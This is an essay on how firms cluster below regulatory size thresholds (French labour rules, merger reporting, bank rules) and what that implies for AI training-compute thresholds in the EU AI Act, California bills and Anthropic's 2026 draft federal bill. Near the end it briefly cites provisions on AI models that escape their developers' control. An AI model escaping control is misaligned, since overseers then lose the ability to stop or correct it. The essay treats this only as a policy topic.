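*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effects using tax records from 1995 to 2007. The number of companies usually falls with size according to a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. French manufacturers followed one such line up to about 45 employees and a lower one from about 59. Between those sizes, there was a cluster of companies with up to 49 employees, followed by a gap.

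Their model turns the drop between the two lines into a cost:

number of companies with n employees ∝ n^−1.8 below the threshold, and T × n^−1.8 well above it

T = (1 + t)^−4

Here, t is the extra cost of labor above the threshold, as a share of wages. The exponent of 4 comes from the paper's estimate of the power law and an assumption about how output grows as a company hires. The main estimate of t is 2.3%, which makes T about 0.91, so there are about 9% fewer companies of each size than the first line predicts. The estimated loss is 3.4% of French GDP if wages cannot fall freely, and 1.3% if they can.

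Other evidence also suggested that companies were avoiding the threshold. Of companies with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size over two successive years, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Companies with just under 50 employees were unusually productive for their size, as expected if some had chosen not to grow. The United States, which had no such rules at 50 employees, had no similar cluster.

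But many of these companies may have had more employees than they reported. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each company's size from payroll records, which are hard for employers to falsify. It used the same definition of size as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

Careless counting could explain some of the difference between the two sources, but not why each size of error was most common where it brought the total to exactly 49. The share of companies that left out one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out two jumped at 51, and so on. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting was important, because companies risked large fines and France had 2,190 inspectors. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, a wrong headcount on the tax form carried no tax penalty,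 and inspectors had little interest in it.

The false figures seem to have helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* workforce passed 49. That number was often the only one employees and unions could see. The law's official measure was different and complicated. Until 2019, the requirement applied only once a company had exceeded 50 full-time equivalents in at least 12 months out of three years, and the company then had another year to comply.

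I find the payroll evidence more convincing about the spike, though it doesn't show how much the duties cost companies that obey them. It is also a reason to be wary of cost tests like SB 1047's, which depend on a developer's own calculation.

Research on mergers examines the effects of changing a threshold, rather than clustering near it. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) studies the 2001 increase using difference-in-differences, which compares the change among newly exempt deals with the change among deals whose treatment stayed the same. A merger boom would affect both groups, so it should not produce a difference between them. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

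In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objected that more mergers between competitors do not by themselves show harm to competition. Later research answers this objection for one industry, American dialysis clinics. As Microeconomic Insights summarizes it, mergers exempt from reporting almost entirely escaped enforcement and made care worse. Reporting every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs. Dialysis patients need a clinic nearby, so even a small merger can leave a town with one provider. The size of a dialysis deal was a poor guide to its harm, just as training cost is a poor guide to the harm a small biology model could do.

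Companies can also set a deal's price just below the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) introduces a study by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart. In the version published in 2023, they found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. Chance is easier to rule out because the threshold is indexed every year. If buyers liked round numbers, deals would cluster at $50 million or $100 million every year. A cluster that moves with the threshold, from just under $126.4 million to just under $133.9 million, is much harder to explain unless companies are pricing deals to stay below it.

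Banks with more than $10 billion in assets are supervised by the federal consumer finance regulator and face a cap on debit card fees. Until 2018 they also had to run yearly stress tests. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao modeled how banks' sizes would be distributed without the Dodd-Frank thresholds, then used the excess of banks just below the thresholds to estimate the cost of the rules. Their estimate was substantial, but significantly lower than banks' own. What companies give up to avoid a rule may be better evidence of its cost than their statements to legislators or estimates from a chatbot assigned the role of compliance officer.

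### Choices for an AI threshold

Indexing matters most for figures that are meant to last. California's $500 million revenue threshold does not adjust automatically. If it were indexed to national output, it would rise to about $653 million in five years at the recent pace of growth. But a developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $653 million in less than five months, so indexing would only slightly delay the heavier duties for most AI companies. It would matter more to slow-growing companies in other industries that train their own models.

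Indexing a revenue threshold to national output works better for covering companies that are large relative to the economy, while indexing it to consumer prices works better for keeping the burden of compliance constant. Neither index tracks the price of computing, so neither corrects a training-cost threshold for changes in that price.

Several small increases in a law's burden give companies less reason to stop growing than one large increase, but the effect of any increase also depends on what a company would give up to avoid it. For example, merger fees rise from $110,000 to $275,000 when a deal reaches $586.9 million. The increase is less than 0.03% of the deal's price, so companies have little reason to restructure a deal to avoid it.

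The period of measurement also affects how easily a company can avoid a threshold. The cap on debit card fees depends on a bank's assets on 31 December, so a bank slightly over $10 billion can sell some loans before then to avoid the cap. A full year of revenue, as in SB 53, is harder to manipulate. In 2019, France postponed many duties until a company had exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could train several generations of models before the duties applied.

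An agency with the power to change a figure may not use it, as the Treasury's record on cash reports shows. The FTC updates its merger thresholds because the law prescribes the calculation and the date. Federal agencies must also adjust their fines for inflation, and Congress has GAO check every year whether they have done so. Most of the 49 agencies that the law could apply to had made the adjustment for 2025 (GAO 2026).

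An AI agency would still need judgment to change a compute threshold, because no formula can determine how dangerous a model is. But a law could at least specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. A revenue threshold could adjust automatically unless the agency chose another figure and gave reasons. A compute threshold could stay at its existing figure, as SB 1047 provided, while an outside auditor reported the delay to the legislature.

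### Where the comparison fails

A bank's size adds to the danger it poses, because the failure of a large bank harms more depositors and lenders. A merger's value is at least loosely related to the sales it affects. Training cost is less directly related to the harm that AI laws try to prevent. Evidence that a size threshold works for banks is therefore weak evidence that one would work for AI.

The statistical methods don't transfer well either. Garicano and colleagues studied about 200,000 manufacturers, while only a handful of developers train models near 10^26 operations. Suppose chance alone would put an average of three training runs a year just below a threshold, and researchers found six in one year. In a simple model where runs fall there independently, chance would produce six or more in about one year in twelve. Among thousands of companies, chance would almost never produce the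 same doubling.

Regulators would have to look for direct evidence about individual developers instead, such as an engineer's message proposing to stop a run early to avoid the law.

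## Why do the EU and most other governments count computation instead?

Lawmakers set thresholds for mergers and banks in money because both are valued in money. A training run can be measured by its cost or by the number of computing operations it uses, and nearly all of the few governments with numerical thresholds for AI models use the number of operations. The European Union's AI Act matters most because it covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained.

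### The EU's presumption

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

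A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to judge during training, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training passes 10^25 operations, unless the provider can persuade the Commission otherwise. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimated that a run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Such a run costs about $14 million in the earlier H100 example and $23 million at the rents of September 2026.

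A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, perhaps because it performs far worse than expected for its operation count. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Article 51, such a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The Commission advises that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The provider of a designated model can ask for a new assessment after six months.

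These two procedures can correct mistakes in both directions, which the final text of SB 1047 did not allow. The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 figure unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The figures in the FRONTIER Act can only go up, and only the legislature can change California's.

The Commission says it wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models. Those models are now trained with at least ten times as much computation as the threshold, so that aim favors raising it. A lawmaker worried about a fixed level of danger would want to lower it as training methods improve. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

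### Where cost comes in

Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating a model, including its number of parameters, its training data, its performance in tests, and its reach among businesses and other users. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, training cost appears within the criterion on computation. The Commission can use the operation count or infer it from "a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training.

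Cost is therefore one kind of evidence about computation, and spending alone never puts a model in the systemic-risk class. If a provider won't disclose its operation count, the Commission might still learn that the training run cost $60 million. That would buy about 6 × 10^25 operations at the 98 cents per 10^18 estimated for Grok 4, or about 2.6 × 10^25 at the H100 rents of September 2026. The estimate is crude, but both figures are well above the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission would not need to decide which price to use.

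Money also matters for fines, which can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Counting the operations

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to estimate the total computation before a large training run begins, and to notify it then if they expect to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

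The training computation of leading models had been growing about fourfold a year when Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*. At that pace, the 30% tolerance equals only about ten weeks of growth. They conclude that the exact method of counting is not critical.

An error of 30% can still matter for a model close to the threshold. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.07 × 10^25 operations, so such an error could put the model on either side. But the calculation needs no rental price, which helps here because Huawei used its own Ascend chips.

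The guidelines also address the fine-tuning problem that troubled SB 1047's drafters. A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, which would cost about $4.7 million at the H100 example's rate. Wiener's 25% rule had no fallback for companies that didn't know the original total.

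The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. That much computing costs about $140,000, so the basic duties can apply to quite small developers.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. It usually added only about 1% to the original computation and made up about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Different companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring again each time would be impractical. The argument that fine-tuning uses little computation has weakened since 2024, as developers have put more computation into reinforcement learning.

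Neither way of counting captures the five- to twentyfold gains that Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, think some later improvements can bring. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, an improvement that adds 1% brings the count to 3.03 × 10^24, but the improved model might perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Its own count would still be below the threshold, so only a designation could subject it to the rules for models above it.

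### Thresholds outside the EU

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. The figure was to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using the number.

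South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the government's rules add conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people.

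In China, an early draft AI law written by scholars listed training computation among the criteria for "critical AI". Many other countries, such as Japan in its 2025 AI law, set no numerical threshold. No national law in force appears to use training cost.

### The case for computation

European lawmakers gave their reasons in one of the Act's introductory notes, published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. They wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and they considered training computation one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time. The note does not mention a threshold in euros, so it isn't clear whether they considered and rejected one.

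Heim and Koessler give a fuller argument, which starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the computation used to train a model and its prediction error. For example, if error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the number of operations, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models have more potential for misuse. People also use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm.

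These relationships do not include price. The jump in H100 rents in September 2026 made a 10^26 run more expensive, but a model trained at the higher price would have been no more capable. Cost can predict ability only because it usually rises with computation, and every change in rents or discounts makes it a worse predictor.

Exchange rates would add another source of error in Europe. Suppose the EU had a €100 million threshold and a training run cost $115 million. The run would cost about €105 million at $1.10 to the euro, so the law would apply, but only about €96 million at $1.20, which would exempt the developer.

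Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts computation usually gets a weaker model. Better methods reduce the computation needed, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, not evasion. That seems too optimistic, given the savings Pistillo and Villalobos found from reusing existing models. Still, a developer under a cost test can keep the same model, with the same dangers, and argue that it cost less to train.

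Another advantage they list is that a compute threshold already spares developers with small budgets, because training costs rise with computation, and it does so without anyone having to agree on a price. On this view, a legislature that sets the right number of operations doesn't need to add a $100 million floor like SB 1047's.

They do not claim that the number of operations measures danger well. Their answer to critics such as Hooker is to use the threshold only as a first filter, which Koessler also proposed with Schuett and Anderljung.

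### What happens when 10^25 gets cheap

A compute threshold protects small developers only while computing stays expensive. If operations per dollar rise 45% a year, the $14 million run in the H100 example would cost about $2.2 million after five years. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller companies over time, the reverse of what happens with a dollar threshold. By public estimates, only a few models were above 10^25 operations in 2023, compared with 33 by mid-2025.

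Heim and Koessler see this as one reason to raise a compute threshold over time, since the rules would otherwise burden companies with fewer resources and cost regulators more to enforce. But the right figure also depends on conditions outside the industry. A lower threshold may make sense if more criminals or hostile states try to misuse AI, while the threshold can rise if society gets better at preventing attacks or recovering from them, because the same models then do less damage. They consider it uncertain whether the threshold should go up or down.

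### The fight over 10^25 in Washington

In October 2026 this became a political argument in the United States. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

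Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that large laboratories could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small rivals. It puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, is about 50 times the threshold.

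Whether the objection holds depends on what accompanies the 10^25 figure. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the draft as a translation of the company's June policy framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also meets one of two financial tests:

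- more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation
- more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* listed computing cost among the measures a law might combine and gave about $100 million a year as an example revenue threshold. Anthropic later changed its position, and the 2026 test has no separate measure of training cost.

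The table applies the June framework to four invented companies whose revenue and spending have been steady for three years. All their revenue comes from AI.

| Company | 10^25 alone | June framework | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 3 × 10^25 operations, $100 million revenue, $150 million yearly AI spending | Covered | None | None | None |
| Software company: 3 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue, $300 million yearly AI spending | Covered | Covered | None | None |
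| Laboratory with no customers: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $1.2 billion yearly AI spending | Covered | Covered | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Growing laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, $300 million revenue, $700 million yearly AI spending | Covered | None | Basic duties | Large developer |

If a bill used only the 10^25 threshold, Sacks would be right about startups. Under the framework's financial tests, the startup in the table has no duties, and almost no other small company would have any. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the proposed scope as covering only a small number of companies.

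The word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because once 10^25 operations cost a couple of million dollars, many software companies could train a model with that much computation, and the compute threshold would exclude few of them. Coverage would then depend mainly on a company's revenue or research budget. Many Silicon Valley companies could have $500 million in AI revenue by then, though they would hardly be the startups Sacks wanted to protect.

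Anthropic argues that the lower figure reflects the current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. The figure's distance from the leading models doesn't refute this. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, as in the earlier example, 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 in 2024. Anthropic also acknowledges that the training needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

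The framework's "or" is its most useful feature because it covers the laboratory with no customers, which has only the basic duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But the framework leaves out the growing laboratory, even though its model was trained with far more than 10^26 operations. The leaked draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the draft uses the framework's test, the growing laboratory could lose its basic duties under SB 53 without gaining any federal ones.

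Safety advocates, by contrast, mostly criticized the draft's rules as too weak. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves, but saw improvements in its provisions on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

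Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law and said it was probably time to reconsider the levels of harm, which Anthropic had taken from California's statutes. Those changes would not address Sacks's objection. Raising the compute threshold would, but a threshold of 10^26 would also exempt the software company in the table, which can easily afford to comply. LawAI recommends combining compute thresholds with exemptions and tiers of duties, which would let a legislature keep the lower threshold and still exempt the startup.
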